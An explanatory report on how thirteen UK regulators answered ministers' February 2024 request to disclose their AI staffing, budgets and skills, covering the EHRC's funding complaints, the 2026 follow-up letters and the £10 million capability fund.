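# What UK regulators said in 2024 about their capacity to regulate AI

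## What ministers asked regulators to disclose

The United Kingdom has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Instead, bodies that Parliament set up for other purposes deal with AI in the activities they already oversee. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is involved when a system processes personal data, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) when an operator wants to use AI on a nuclear site. In February 2024 ministers asked a group of these regulators to explain publicly how they were approaching AI and whether they had the people, money and skills for it. Thirteen did so that spring, each in its own "strategic update". Comparing the updates takes some care because ministers let each regulator decide what to include.

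### Five principles for existing regulators

The approach comes from a white paper (a statement of government policy) of March 2023. It set out five principles for AI in every sector. Ministers chose to rely on existing regulators to put them into effect instead of passing new legislation, as LexBlog, a site for legal commentary, summarised the position in 2024. Each regulator interprets the principles within its remit, meaning the activities and organisations that the law puts under it. Ofcom (2024), the communications regulator, glossed them roughly as follows:

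- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work safely and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** Ofcom's gloss only repeats the name: systems should be appropriately transparent and explainable.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
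- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The principles have no legal force of their own, so a regulator that wants to act on one must use powers it already has under existing legislation. Regulators have also interpreted them differently. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts three of the five as relevant to workplace health and safety, leaving out fairness and contestability. ONR (2024) considered itself already well aligned with all five. According to *Regulating AI*, Whittaker's note for the law firm Burges Salmon, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) broadly supported the approach but thought the principles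 put too little weight on equality and human rights. Regulators are expected to interpret the principles, so these differences are compatible with the scheme, but they mean that applying the principles can involve a good deal of new work at one regulator and very little at another.

A single product can also fall under several regulators' remits. A tool that sifts job applications raises data protection questions for the ICO and discrimination questions for the EHRC. Four of the regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and Ofcom, could already coordinate on such overlaps through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote to their chief executives in the month the white paper was published. According to DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to regulating Artificial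 Intelligence* (2023), the letter identified ways for the forum to support the new framework. By 2024 the government was also funding the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service for AI innovators run by the DRCF.

### The letters of February 2024

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told Parliament in a written statement on 6 February 2024 that the government was publishing its response to the white paper consultation (Donelan, 2024). The letters to regulators, which were part of the same exercise, set a deadline of 30 April. DSIT released them on 15 February.

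The copies to Ofcom and the Legal Services Board are dated 1 February, and the CMA's is dated 14 February. Going by these dates, the CMA had eleven weeks to reply and the other two had nearly thirteen. The real difference may have been smaller, because in the CMA's copy ministers still said they would publish the request alongside the consultation response, which had been published eight days earlier. The date may only record when somebody finalised the letter.

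Donelan usually signed the letters with the minister whose department covered the regulator's field. Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, co-signed the letter to the CMA, and Alex Chalk, the justice secretary, co-signed the one to the Legal Services Board. The City minister, Bim Afolami, joined Donelan in writing to the FCA and the Bank of England, as the law blog Regulation Tomorrow reported. The ministers gave nearly the same reasons in each letter. Respondents to the consultation had wanted more detail on how regulators would interpret the principles, so that industry could prepare, government could coordinate and civil society could scrutinise. Donelan and Chalk (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and MoJ Secretaries of State*, added that respondents also wanted to be sure regulators were taking AI seriously. The letter to Ofcom omits this and instead includes thanks for Ofcom's initiative.

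Donelan (2024), in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, described the framework as non-statutory "for the time being" and said that ministers might later need to place regulators under a duty to have due regard to the principles. The Legal Services Board received the same warning. The CMA's letter also describes the framework as non-statutory for the time being, but does not mention a possible duty.

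DSIT's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* (2024) calls its recipients an "initial set" and encourages all other regulators to consider publishing updates too. A minister confirmed, in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, that neither the white paper nor the consultation response had named the regulators that the framework covered. The list of recipients, though incomplete, was therefore the closest thing to an official statement of which regulators mattered most for AI.

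### What the annex asked for

Each letter had an annex listing eight suggested items to cover, worded almost identically in the copies for the CMA, Ofcom and the Legal Services Board. Most concern activity: how AI falls within the regulator's legislation, what the regulator has done about the principles, what guidance it has issued or plans to issue, how it assesses risks ranging from bias to cyber security, and how it handles overlaps with other regulators. The last item is the regulator's plans for the following 12 months.

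Capability is the seventh item. Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, asked for an explanation of the regulator's current capability to address AI risks and of how this compared with the capability it needed. They wanted an assessment, "quantified if possible", of:

- (a) how many people spend all or part of their time on "AI-related issues";
- (b) how much money the regulator has set aside for them;
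- (c) which skills and expertise it requires to regulate AI well in its sector.

In the eighth item, ministers asked each regulator what it was doing to close any capability gap, meaning the difference between what it has and what it says it needs.

The questions were sensible but loosely worded. Ministers asked for the number of people rather than full-time equivalents, so an official who spends an afternoon a month on AI counts the same under (a) as a full-time machine-learning engineer. They also didn't define "AI-related issues". Ofsted (2024), the inspectorate for schools and children's services in England, uses AI itself, most notably in its risk assessment of good schools, and could fairly have either counted the analysts who look after that tool or left them out. The CMA's letter made the boundary no clearer, because it invited an account of the regulator's own uses of AI alongside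 its oversight of other people's. The budget question doesn't specify a period or whether to include salaries. Ministers asked in (c) which skills a regulator requires, so a regulator could answer in full without revealing which of those skills it lacked. Only the opening request, to compare capability with need, would require that information.

These disclosures were optional. In their letters, ministers told each regulator that, being independent, it was "best placed to determine" the update's "form and substance". The annex listed things that regulators "may want to consider including" and allowed them to point to material they had already published. A regulator could therefore leave headcount and budget out of its update without breaching any duty. A missing number is hard to interpret because it may mean that nobody at the regulator works on AI, that nobody has counted, or that the regulator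 preferred not to say.

Some regulators, including Ofcom and the CMA, followed the annex closely enough to give capability its own heading. The CMA's published outline (CMA (2024)) lists its AI capabilities between its work on risks and the coming changes to its powers. The government seems to have been only mildly interested in the headcount and budget figures. When it posted the updates on 1 May, it condensed the annex into four points that included the comparison of capability with requirements but omitted both figures.

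### Thirteen updates

Sources disagree on how many regulators replied. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, counted 12 and dated all the replies 30 April, although at least seven had come out earlier. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted 13, and the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) also lists 13 updates by name. The Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), its arm for supervising banks and insurers, count as one because they answered jointly in *The Bank and the PRA’s response to DSIT/HMT* (2024).

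The thirteen regulators do very different jobs, so the same number of people working on AI would mean something different at each. The CMA and the ICO deal with firms in every sector. Ofqual covers qualifications and assessments in England alone (Ofqual, 2024). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a statutory framework for physical products, and its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) starts from that responsibility. The Legal Services Board oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers directly, such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority, as Whittaker explains in a companion note.

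| Regulator | Job | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Telecoms, post, broadcasting, online safety | 26 March |
| Bank of England, with the PRA | Financial stability; supervision of banks and insurers | 22 April |
| FCA | Conduct of financial firms and markets | 22 April |
| Ofsted | Inspection of schools and children's services in England | 24 April |
| Ofqual | Qualifications and assessments in England | 24 April |
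| CMA | Competition and consumer protection | 29 April |
| Legal Services Board | Oversight of the regulators of legal services | 29 April |
| EHRC | Equality and human rights | 30 April |
| ICO | Data protection | 30 April (one source: 1 May) |
| MHRA | Medicines, medical devices, blood components | 30 April |
| Ofgem | Gas and electricity markets | 30 April |
| HSE | Workplace health and safety | End of April |
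| ONR | Nuclear safety and security | April |

Law firms differ on when the ICO published its strategic approach. Sidley's *ICO Publishes Its Strategic Approach to Regulating AI* gives 30 April, while Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes strategic approach to AI* gives 1 May, the day the government posted the whole set. The difference doesn't matter, since the deadline had no legal force. The evidence for HSE's date is weaker because its page now shows only a revision date of September 2025. The end-of-April date comes from Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a law firm's monthly bulletin.

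Some regulators also had other work unfinished at the deadline. Ofgem published its update (Ofgem, 2024) more than two weeks before its call for input on AI in the energy sector closed on 17 May. The update was light, according to techUK, which expected the consultation to fill it out. By contrast, techUK rated the four DRCF members' plans the most comprehensive. Ofcom and the other members had worked together on digital markets for years, so a thin update from a regulator outside the forum may partly reflect a later start.

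The government said it would review the updates as part of its work on the regulatory framework. It also listed the support on offer: guidance on the principles, a proposed steering committee, the DRCF hub and £10 million for regulators' AI capabilities.

### The request of January 2026

Ministers wrote to regulators again on 28 January 2026, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked each regulator for a plan, by May 2026, showing how it would help enable safe innovation with AI. For the plan, they suggested guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that can handle products that change after approval, work on releasing anonymised or synthetic data, and sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision. They also asked for an annual report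 on how the regulator's approach had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth.

In the letter, ministers do not mention the five principles or ask about staff, budget or skills. Their closest request is for "transparent metrics" on actions and outcomes in the annual report. A regulator could meet both requests in full without disclosing how many people it has working on AI or whether it thinks that number is enough.

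That description is based on a template letter. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) notes that some departments made small changes for individual regulators, so one of the letters might have asked for more, but the available evidence suggests that none did. In the letter to the Civil Aviation Authority, which the CAA has published, the passage asking for a plan matches the template. In the Bank of England's reply, the deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) list only the plan and the annual reporting as what ministers had asked for. They proposed to do the reporting through the PRA's existing Business Plan and Annual Report. In Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the letters asked for plans with clear and ambitious goals and for yearly reports, and did not mention resources (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

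The recipients also changed. Nineteen regulators received the 2026 letter, and ten of them (counting the PRA as the Bank of England) had published updates in 2024. The nine new recipients include the Environment Agency, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator. The EHRC, ONR and Ofcom were no longer included.

Ofcom responded anyway, publishing Ofcom (2026) on 4 June, which it presents as an answer to the government's call for regulators to show how they support growth. The 2026 edition drops the 2024 chapter on Ofcom's capability to address AI risks, though its introduction mentions staff training and investment in Ofcom's internal AI capabilities. Ofqual's new document came out on 16 July 2026 and replaced the 2024 update on the same government web page, under a new reference number. Old links to Ofqual's reply to the 2024 letter now lead to the 2026 text.

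## Staff and skills each regulator reported

Ministers had asked for the number of people working wholly or partly on AI, but the larger regulators mostly gave other figures. Ofcom counted staff it regards as AI experts. The Bank of England, the CMA and the FCA counted data and technology staff in general, many of whom also do other work. The MHRA estimated the staff time spent on AI, which for regulating AI products came to about three full-time posts. That figure is not directly comparable with Ofcom's 60 or the CMA's 80, because the three regulators counted different things. The MHRA's method would probably have produced much smaller numbers for the other two.

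### An earlier attempt to count

The year before, a written question in Parliament had asked several departments how many staff at each of their regulators worked wholly on regulating AI, and how many partly. Parallel Parliament's copy, *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023), is dated 8 June. In the reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, DSIT gave no number for the ICO or Ofcom because both did their AI work as part of wider activity, which made the AI share hard to separate out. The energy department replied that Ofgem was not directly responsible for regulating AI and had spent none of its budget on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*. By the following spring, Ofgem was among the regulators publishing a strategic update on AI.

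The business department did supply a figure for the CMA, in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*. CMA staff logged about 2,300 hours between 27 March and 2 June 2023 on a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build AI products. The department converted this to about seven full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure that counts two people working half-time as one. The conversion is plausible, because seven people sharing 2,300 hours over ten weeks would each work about 33 hours a week, close to full time in a spring with several bank holidays. Logged hours are good evidence, but these cover a single project, and the department added that other CMA work might also relate to AI.

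DSIT therefore knew in 2023 that at least two regulators would struggle to produce a headcount. The annex to the 2024 letters still included a request for one, in a looser form that combined full-time and part-time work into a single number.

### The MHRA and the Bank of England

The MHRA described three roles involving AI and gave staffing for two of them. It had about three FTE regulating AI products that count as medical devices, and expected this to rise to about 7.5 during 2024/25. It had around 15 FTE working on its own use of AI, mainly in its digital technology and safety surveillance groups. The projects it described include checking licence applications for gaps, coding reports of side effects and finding websites that sell fake medicines. The MHRA gave no number for its third role, judging evidence that companies have produced with AI. It said it asks the same questions about a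 product's safety whatever the type of evidence, which may be why it did not count a separate team for this work.

Adding the MHRA's two figures to get 18 people would overstate the staff overseeing other people's AI sixfold, because only three do that work. The figure of 15 is also ambiguous. The MHRA described this work as integrated with other work, so the number could be the AI share of a larger group's time or the full size of a group that does some AI work. The count of three excludes the independent conformity assessment bodies that check riskier devices before sale, as well as an advisory group of outside experts in software and AI that the MHRA could call on. The MHRA planned to move many AI products out of the lowest risk class, which does not require a check by these bodies.

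The Bank of England gave no total. In its reply, Woods and Breeden (2024) wrote that overall resourcing would be hard to capture precisely, because the work draws on staff from across the institution. As an example, they said that about 40 people from the Bank and the PRA, including lawyers, policy staff, data specialists and supervisors of banks and insurers, had supported a 2022 discussion paper on AI. This is a count of people working partly on AI, as requested in the annex, but it covers only one project.

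Woods and Breeden also reported that the Bank had 82 data scientists in September 2023, including 37 on the monetary policy side and 30 at the PRA. They counted "a further 10" in the directorate that supervises payment systems and clearing houses. The 82 may include these ten, since the other two groups account for only 67 people, or the ten may be additional. The Advanced Analytics division, the Bank's centre of expertise in machine learning, had close to 20 full-time equivalent staff. A PRA division for data and regulatory technology had about 35, but only a quarter of them, roughly nine, were building machine-learning tools and running the related skills work. The 82 probably includes some of these staff.

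### Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA

Ofcom reported having over 100 technology experts in its data and technology teams, including about 60 AI experts. It did not define "AI expert", but it said some of its staff had experience developing software that estimates a person's age from images, an app that checks speech for harm to people with protected characteristics, and a tool that puts invisible watermarks on pictures. People who can build such tools are well placed to question companies that sell them. Ofcom did not say how many of the 60 were working on AI regulation in March 2024.

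The CMA reported staff numbers for its data and digital markets work, but not for AI specifically. Its Data, Technology and Analytics unit had over 80 people, including data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists. About 70 people worked in its Digital Markets Unit, which it had set up ahead of a new law on competition in digital markets. It planned to have around 200 people across the organisation working on digital markets once that law took effect. It had also appointed nine independent Digital Experts to advise on cases and help train its teams.

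The CMA described the 200 as a total for the whole organisation, so it presumably includes the 70 and may include some of the 80. Digital markets work also covers much more than AI. Somebody hired to study competition between app stores could count towards the 200 without examining an AI system.

The FCA's best-known staffing figure comes from the foreword to its *AI Update*, which mentions the recruitment of over 75 data scientists. The figure counts people who joined over an unspecified period and does not show how many had left by April 2024. Others soon treated it as the number in post. A freedom of information request, published as the FCA's *Information on employment of data scientists* (2024), cited a House of Lords report as stating that the FCA "has more than 75 data scientists". The requester evidently found the job title too vague and asked instead how many staff write code in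 languages such as Python or R, by department and grade.

### Regulators without a headcount

ONR (2024) had set up an AI-focused team of specialist safety and security inspectors but did not give its size. A small team might have been enough, since nobody in the civil nuclear sector was yet using AI in critical safety or security functions. HSE says it has an interest group that shares knowledge about AI across the organisation, and that it is building capability in its specialist and scientific areas. It gives no numbers, but its page dates from September 2025, so the April 2024 wording may have been different.

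The EHRC was much more direct about its limits. It said it lacked the resources to regulate AI as it would like, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond*. In *EHRC and ICO plans for 2024/25*, a note by the law firm Freeths, the outline for the ICO has four headings: AI's benefits and dangers, data protection law, the ICO's own activity, and forthcoming consultations and guidance. None is about staffing, but an account of the ICO's own activity could easily include it, so the list is weak evidence that the ICO left staffing out.

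The clearest statement of a skills shortage at Ofgem comes from outside the regulator. The UK government's *A review of Ofgem call for evidence summary of responses* reports that respondents widely agreed Ofgem needed stronger skills in financial analysis, engineering, AI and cybersecurity. They also wanted it to recruit people with direct industry experience.

Seven of the thirteen regulators compare as follows.

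| Regulator | AI specialists | Data and technology staff | People working on AI | Hiring and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | About 60 | Over 100, including the 60 | Not given | Data and AI literacy programme for all staff |
| CMA | Not given | Over 80 in its data unit | Not given | About 200 people planned for digital markets (about 70 in the dedicated unit in 2024); nine outside advisers |
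| FCA | Not given | Over 75 data scientists recruited | Not given | Technical recruitment since 2021; no target |
| Bank of England | Not given | 82 data scientists, possibly 92 | No total; about 40 on one 2022 paper | Compulsory technology training for supervisors; no change in staffing expected |
| MHRA | Not given | Not given | About 3 FTE on AI products; about 15 FTE on its own use of AI | Rise to about 7.5 FTE on AI products |
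| ONR | A team of unstated size | Not given | Not given | Inspector training "when appropriate" |
| HSE (2025 text) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Building capability in specialist and scientific areas |

### Adding and ranking the figures

The staff counts for Ofcom (60), the CMA (80), the FCA (75) and the Bank (82) can't be added to give a reliable total of AI staff. They include forensic specialists and economic forecasters as well as AI experts, and an unknown number of the people counted had since left. One count dates from September 2023 and others from the following spring.

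Ranking the regulators is also unreliable. The Bank had about nine, 20, 35, 40, 82 or 92 AI staff, depending on which group is counted. The lowest figure is just above the MHRA's forecast for 2024/25, and the highest is close to Ofcom's total number of technology experts. A fair ranking would also need to account for workload, since the PRA supervises around 1,330 firms and ONR had no critical uses of AI to inspect.

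The MHRA's answer exposed it to criticism when techUK quoted its three FTE as evidence of "a desperate need for additional resources". techUK may well be right, since three people is very few for a field that so many companies are entering. But neither the CMA nor the FCA had published a comparable number, so nobody could say whether they were better staffed for the same kind of work. If ministers want candid figures in future, they will have to ask every regulator for the same figure.

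### Generalists and data teams

The published figures count specialists, so they are too low if officials who deal with AI in their ordinary work should also count. The Bank argued along these lines. Its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so Woods and Breeden thought its work on AI benefited most from general policy development by people who deal with model risk, data, operational resilience and day-to-day supervision. Ofcom's plans for 2024/25 support the same point, since many of its projects would consider the effects of AI even where the plan did not mention those effects. At the CMA, economists and lawyers outside the data unit had also built up experience in digital markets.

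Counting everyone in a data team overestimates the number of people regulating AI, because these teams also do a lot of other work. The Bank uses machine learning to forecast economic growth and to predict which banks will run into trouble. The FCA's Advanced Analytics unit builds tools that spot scam websites and test how well firms screen customers against sanctions lists. The CMA's data unit was helping to lead an internal digital programme that covered the CMA's own use of AI. This work does help with regulation somewhat, because staff who build such tools learn how the ones in regulated firms work, as Woods and Breeden argued.

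These errors run in opposite directions, but nobody has measured either, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Which one matters more depends on the task. A bank supervisor with some training can decide whether existing governance rules cover a new credit model, but inspecting the model itself takes someone who could have built one. The CMA expected to gain powers to test the systems of the largest technology firms. It would have been useful to know how many of the 80 people it reported could run those tests, but the CMA said only that "a number of colleagues" had relevant expertise.

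A better question would have asked how many full-time-equivalent staff worked on overseeing other people's AI and how many on the regulator's own use of AI, with specialists shown separately. The MHRA distinguished these two kinds of work without being asked, and the CMA's time records show that at least one large regulator could have measured the hours spent on a defined project.

### Missing skills and plans to fill them

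The regulators answered the annex's questions about skills and capability gaps in even less detail. The FCA repeated the request almost word for word, then described a division created in 2021 and the kinds of specialists it had recruited, in data science, AI, data governance, product development, cloud architecture and engineering. It did not say how many people it needed or which of these skills it was still short of. Ofcom said it continually reviewed its capabilities to make sure it had the right expertise. The CMA said it needed significant expertise to evaluate and investigate AI systems and, if necessary, take enforcement action.

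None of the seven regulators in the table named a specific skill it lacked. The MHRA came closest, with a plan to explore what capabilities it would need for generative AI, which suggests that it did not yet know in April 2024. Regulators may have held back because publishing their weaknesses would also reveal them to the firms they investigate.

Only three of the seven regulators said how they expected staff numbers to change. The MHRA forecast that its small team for AI products would more than double. The CMA's plan for 200 people was far larger, but this was because of the new digital markets law, and the CMA would have needed most of those people without any growth in AI. The Bank expected no change in the resources it devoted to regulating firms' use of AI, although it would reassign analysts and supervisors as needed. That is consistent with its view that AI is mostly a matter for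 generalists.

Regulators more commonly reported training their staff. Bank and PRA supervisors follow a compulsory curriculum on the fundamentals of emerging technologies, with optional courses that go deeper into AI. Ofcom was running a data literacy programme and sharing research with REPHRAIN, an academic centre that studies privacy and online harm. ONR planned training through its in-house academy, new guidance for inspectors and "innovation cafés" where staff could discuss new technologies. These measures could teach generalists to oversee AI competently and fairly cheaply. It is hard to judge whether they did, because the regulators described the courses but didn't report how many people had completed them.

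### Changes since 2024

Ofcom said in both June 2025 and February 2026 that it had over 100 technology experts and about 60 AI experts. This is surprising given how quickly AI changed in that period. Recruitment may have only just kept pace with departures, or Ofcom may have reused an old estimate. Its June 2026 strategy leaves out the chapter on capability, where the numbers first appeared.

On 4 February 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom on whether regulators had the resources, expertise and powers to deal with harms from AI. Computer Weekly reported from the hearing that the UK needed more funding for regulators and closer cooperation between them.

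Staffing at the CMA's Digital Markets Unit fell by 16 per cent after it gained its new powers, according to figures that Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers*, obtained from freedom of information disclosures. The fall is measured from the date of the powers, not from April 2024, so it can't be subtracted from the original 70. It also doesn't show what happened to the plan for 200, which covered people across the whole CMA. But the unit was central to that planned expansion, so a fall of this size makes the 2024 target a poor guide to the CMA's current staffing.

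In a later statement, HSE lists its priorities for 2026/27, including new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, a possible innovation hub, and research into how relying on AI affects people's performance in hazardous industries. The statement still gives no headcount, and the priorities do not include hiring or training HSE staff.

In May 2026, ONR published findings from a regulatory sandbox involving two AI applications. One of the three main lessons concerned the technical skills people need to develop and assess AI systems. ONR was also paying for further training for its inspectors (ONR, 2026). It planned to review the project a year later, including how use of the two applications had developed.

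## Funding and the equality regulator's stated limits

In the annex, ministers had also asked how much money each regulator had set aside for AI. The EHRC was unusually blunt, saying in April 2024 that it could not afford to do more on the white paper principles than would fit into work it had already planned. Its answer described both a shortage of money and a decision about how to spend what it had.

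### The EHRC's argument

Smulian reports in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* that the EHRC said the use of AI could break equality and human rights law in many ways. It compared AI with Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose faults contributed to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. The EHRC argued that today's AI systems are far more powerful and complex than Horizon, so regulators need enough resources to oversee them.

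The equality regulator said that applying the five principles would add to its existing work and require extra money. "As yet, government has not provided any additional resources", it said. It would therefore build the principles into the compliance and enforcement work it had already planned, and into its advice to governments and parliaments. Doing more would mean moving significant resources away from other work, which it said was "not possible within our current strategic commitments and existing budget", so it had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the principles during its current strategic plan. The plan covered 2022 to 2025, so this ruled out guidance for about a year at most.

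Ministers had announced in February £10 million for regulators' AI capabilities but had not yet launched the fund, so the EHRC was right that it had received no extra money.

The EHRC still took on a fair amount of AI work. The EHRC's *News from the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2024), a newsletter sent two days after the deadline, lists four areas of focus for 2024/25:

- digital exclusion, particularly of older and disabled people trying to use local services;
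- AI in recruitment;
- ways to reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems;
- police use of facial recognition.

AI and digital exclusion together made up one of 14 priority areas in the EHRC's business plan that year. LexBlog reported that the EHRC worked on bias with partners including the ICO and the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Sharing the work presumably made it cheaper.

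In June 2023, responding to the white paper, the EHRC had already said that it needed to expand to deal with AI and could not do so without government funding. In *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns*, it also urged the government to fund other regulators properly, including the members of the DRCF. Ministers therefore had about ten months' notice of the complaint, but they did not address it when they posted the thirteen updates on 1 May 2024. The government thanked the regulators for replying promptly and listed the £10 million among its support measures.

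### Incapacity or priorities

The EHRC could probably have written guidance on the principles if it had put them first. The "strategic commitments" that prevented this were largely its own, and AI had been one of its priorities since 2022. In September 2024, five months after the update, the EHRC published a package of guidance to help public bodies use AI while complying with data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies and decisions affect equality. The package may have cost less to produce than guidance on the principles would have, because the EHRC had already issued some guidance on AI and the duty. But it shows that the EHRC had the staff and money to produce guidance on AI.

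The EHRC used its resources on a legal duty that it can enforce. That seems sensible, because a public body that ignores the equality duty is breaking the law, while an organisation that ignores the white paper principles may not be. The EHRC could also decline to spend resources on the principles because they were not statutory. In its 2023 response, it had been open to a statutory approach if one proved necessary, according to Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI EHRC’s response to UK Government White Paper*. If ministers had then imposed a duty to have regard to the principles, the EHRC would have had to find money for that work.

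The claim that regulators lack capacity is stronger for investigations, which cost more than guidance. A few officials could draft guidance in some months, but investigating whether a recruitment tool discriminates may require people who can test the software, as well as lawyers to bring a case. Anna Boaden of the EHRC made a similar point in evidence to a parliamentary committee. She called AI a new area of work for the EHRC and said that it was critical to have the right technical capabilities.

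Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that its budget had originally been the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions. If that was right, and the budget has since lost value while the EHRC's duties have grown, any optional project takes money from work the law requires, and the EHRC has very little room to set priorities.

### A budget of £17.1 million

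Stephenson said on 4 February that the EHRC's budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012 and had been frozen since, with a small cost-of-living increase expected in the coming financial year (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). She described this as "a 35% cut over the last 10 years". Meanwhile, the EHRC had taken on extra responsibilities, such as gender pay gap reporting.

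With the budget frozen at £17.1 million, a 35 per cent cut in its purchasing power can only come from inflation. Prices would have to rise by about 54 per cent (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). To restore the original purchasing power, the government would have to raise the budget to about £26.3 million, an increase of £9.2 million a year.

Whether prices rose that much depends on when the freeze began, and the dates conflict. Stephenson said the freeze began in 2012 but measured the cut over ten years, which would put the start at about 2016. According to LexBlog, the EHRC's 2024 update also said the budget had been static since 2016. These accounts would be consistent if the government chose the figure in 2012 and brought the budget down to it by 2016, but that is a guess. The EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2028* says only that the budget has decreased since 2010 while the EHRC's duties have expanded.

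A 54 per cent rise in prices since 2012 is a little over 3 per cent a year. The same rise over ten years would be about 4.4 per cent a year, which is high even with the surge in prices in 2022 and 2023. Stephenson did not name a measure of inflation. The retail prices index usually rises faster than the consumer prices index, so the choice between them could change the result by several percentage points.

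The 35 per cent figure is therefore only approximate, but the loss was certainly large, and the EHRC's complaint doesn't depend on the exact number. Even at the Bank of England's target inflation rate of 2 per cent a year, a frozen budget would have lost 18 per cent of its value in ten years and 24 per cent in fourteen, and actual inflation was higher.

### Industry fees and government grants

At the same hearing, the other two regulators were less worried about money. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom called the pace of change a challenge, but one "that we are resourced to meet". William Malcolm of the ICO said it could always do more with more money but worked within what it had. Regulators may not like to tell a committee that they are struggling, and the EHRC had an obvious reason to ask for funds in public, but the contrast also reflects their different sources of funding.

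Ofcom raises most of its income from the industries it regulates. The ICO funds its data protection work mainly through an annual charge on organisations that handle personal data. The FCA and the PRA charge levies on financial firms, Ofgem collects licence fees from energy companies, and ONR charges nuclear operators for most of its work. The Legal Services Board collects a levy from the bodies that regulate lawyers. The EHRC, the CMA, Ofqual and Ofsted depend mostly on government money, while HSE and the MHRA combine it with charges to industry.

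A regulator funded by fees can pass the cost of new AI work on to the firms that create the need for it, usually after consulting them. It isn't completely free to do this. Ministers set the ICO's charge in regulations, for example, and firms complain when levies rise. A regulator funded by a grant has to persuade the government to pay, in competition with everything else the government funds, or cut something else. Equality law covers employers and service providers across the whole economy, but the EHRC has no equivalent of the ICO's charge to spread the cost among them.

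A regulator that depends on government funding can still expand. The CMA was able to plan a large expansion of its digital markets work in 2024 because ministers were giving it a new statutory role. The EHRC had no new statutory role in AI. Ministers had asked it to apply non-statutory principles with its existing powers, which made it easier for them to expect it to do the work without extra funding.

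### AI budgets in the other updates

Ministers had wanted to know how much money each regulator devoted to AI, but there is little sign that they found out. LexBlog summarised eight of the updates, and the only budget figure in its summaries is the EHRC's £17.1 million for all its work. LexBlog also concluded that most regulators had highlighted resource constraints and the need to prioritise, but only its summary of the EHRC's update mentions a constraint on resources. The summaries are short, however, and may leave out complaints that the other regulators made in passing.

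The difficulty of identifying spending on AI was already apparent in the replies to the parliamentary question of June 2023. The only spending figure in them was zero, for Ofgem, and DSIT had been unable to separate the AI work of the ICO and Ofcom from their other work. A regulator that doesn't know how much of its officials' time goes on AI can't calculate how much of its salary bill does.

The lack of figures weakened the regulators' case for more money. A minister who wanted to help would have needed to know what each regulator was spending, what it wanted to add and how much that would cost. Even the EHRC, which complained most openly, supported its case with its total budget, which shows that it was short of money in general but not how much proper regulation of AI would cost.

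### The £10 million

The government announced the fund on 6 February 2024, the same day as its response to the white paper consultation. The government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* said the money would "prepare and upskill" regulators to deal with the risks and opportunities of AI. The fund was a small part of a package of over £100 million, which also covered AI research. In *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, Tarran (2024) asked whether the fund would be enough to answer criticism that the government had been "too slow" to equip regulators.

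At first, it was not clear which regulators could apply to the fund. IAPP's *With whitepaper response, UK takes more hands-off AI approach* treated the fund as meant for the same regulators that ministers had asked for updates. It reported that those regulators would be "required" to reply by 30 April, although the request was voluntary. LexBlog said more loosely that the money was earmarked for all the relevant regulators.

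Dividing the £10 million equally among the thirteen regulators would have given each about £770,000. The government planned to allocate the money over two financial years, so each would have received roughly £385,000 a year. That would pay for four specialists if each cost £90,000 a year, including pension and overheads. Four people would have covered most of the growth the MHRA forecast in its small team for AI products. The same amount would have added about 2 per cent to the EHRC's annual budget. The whole £10 million is close to what the EHRC would need every year to reverse a 35 per cent cut.

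Nobody had promised to split the money equally, and doing so would have been a poor choice. The FCA can raise funds from banks and insurers, so an extra £0.77 million would have made much less difference there than at the EHRC. Temporary money is also better suited to training, software and short projects than to permanent posts, because a regulator that hires four specialists on a two-year fund must pay them from another source in the third year.

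The fund was slow to start. When a minister was asked how much of the £10 million the government had allocated, the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* gave no amount. Officials were still working out how to distribute it. The government expected to launch the fund that summer and allocate the money during 2024/25 and 2025/26, but a general election brought in a new government in July 2024. It remains unclear how much regulators eventually received or what they spent it on.

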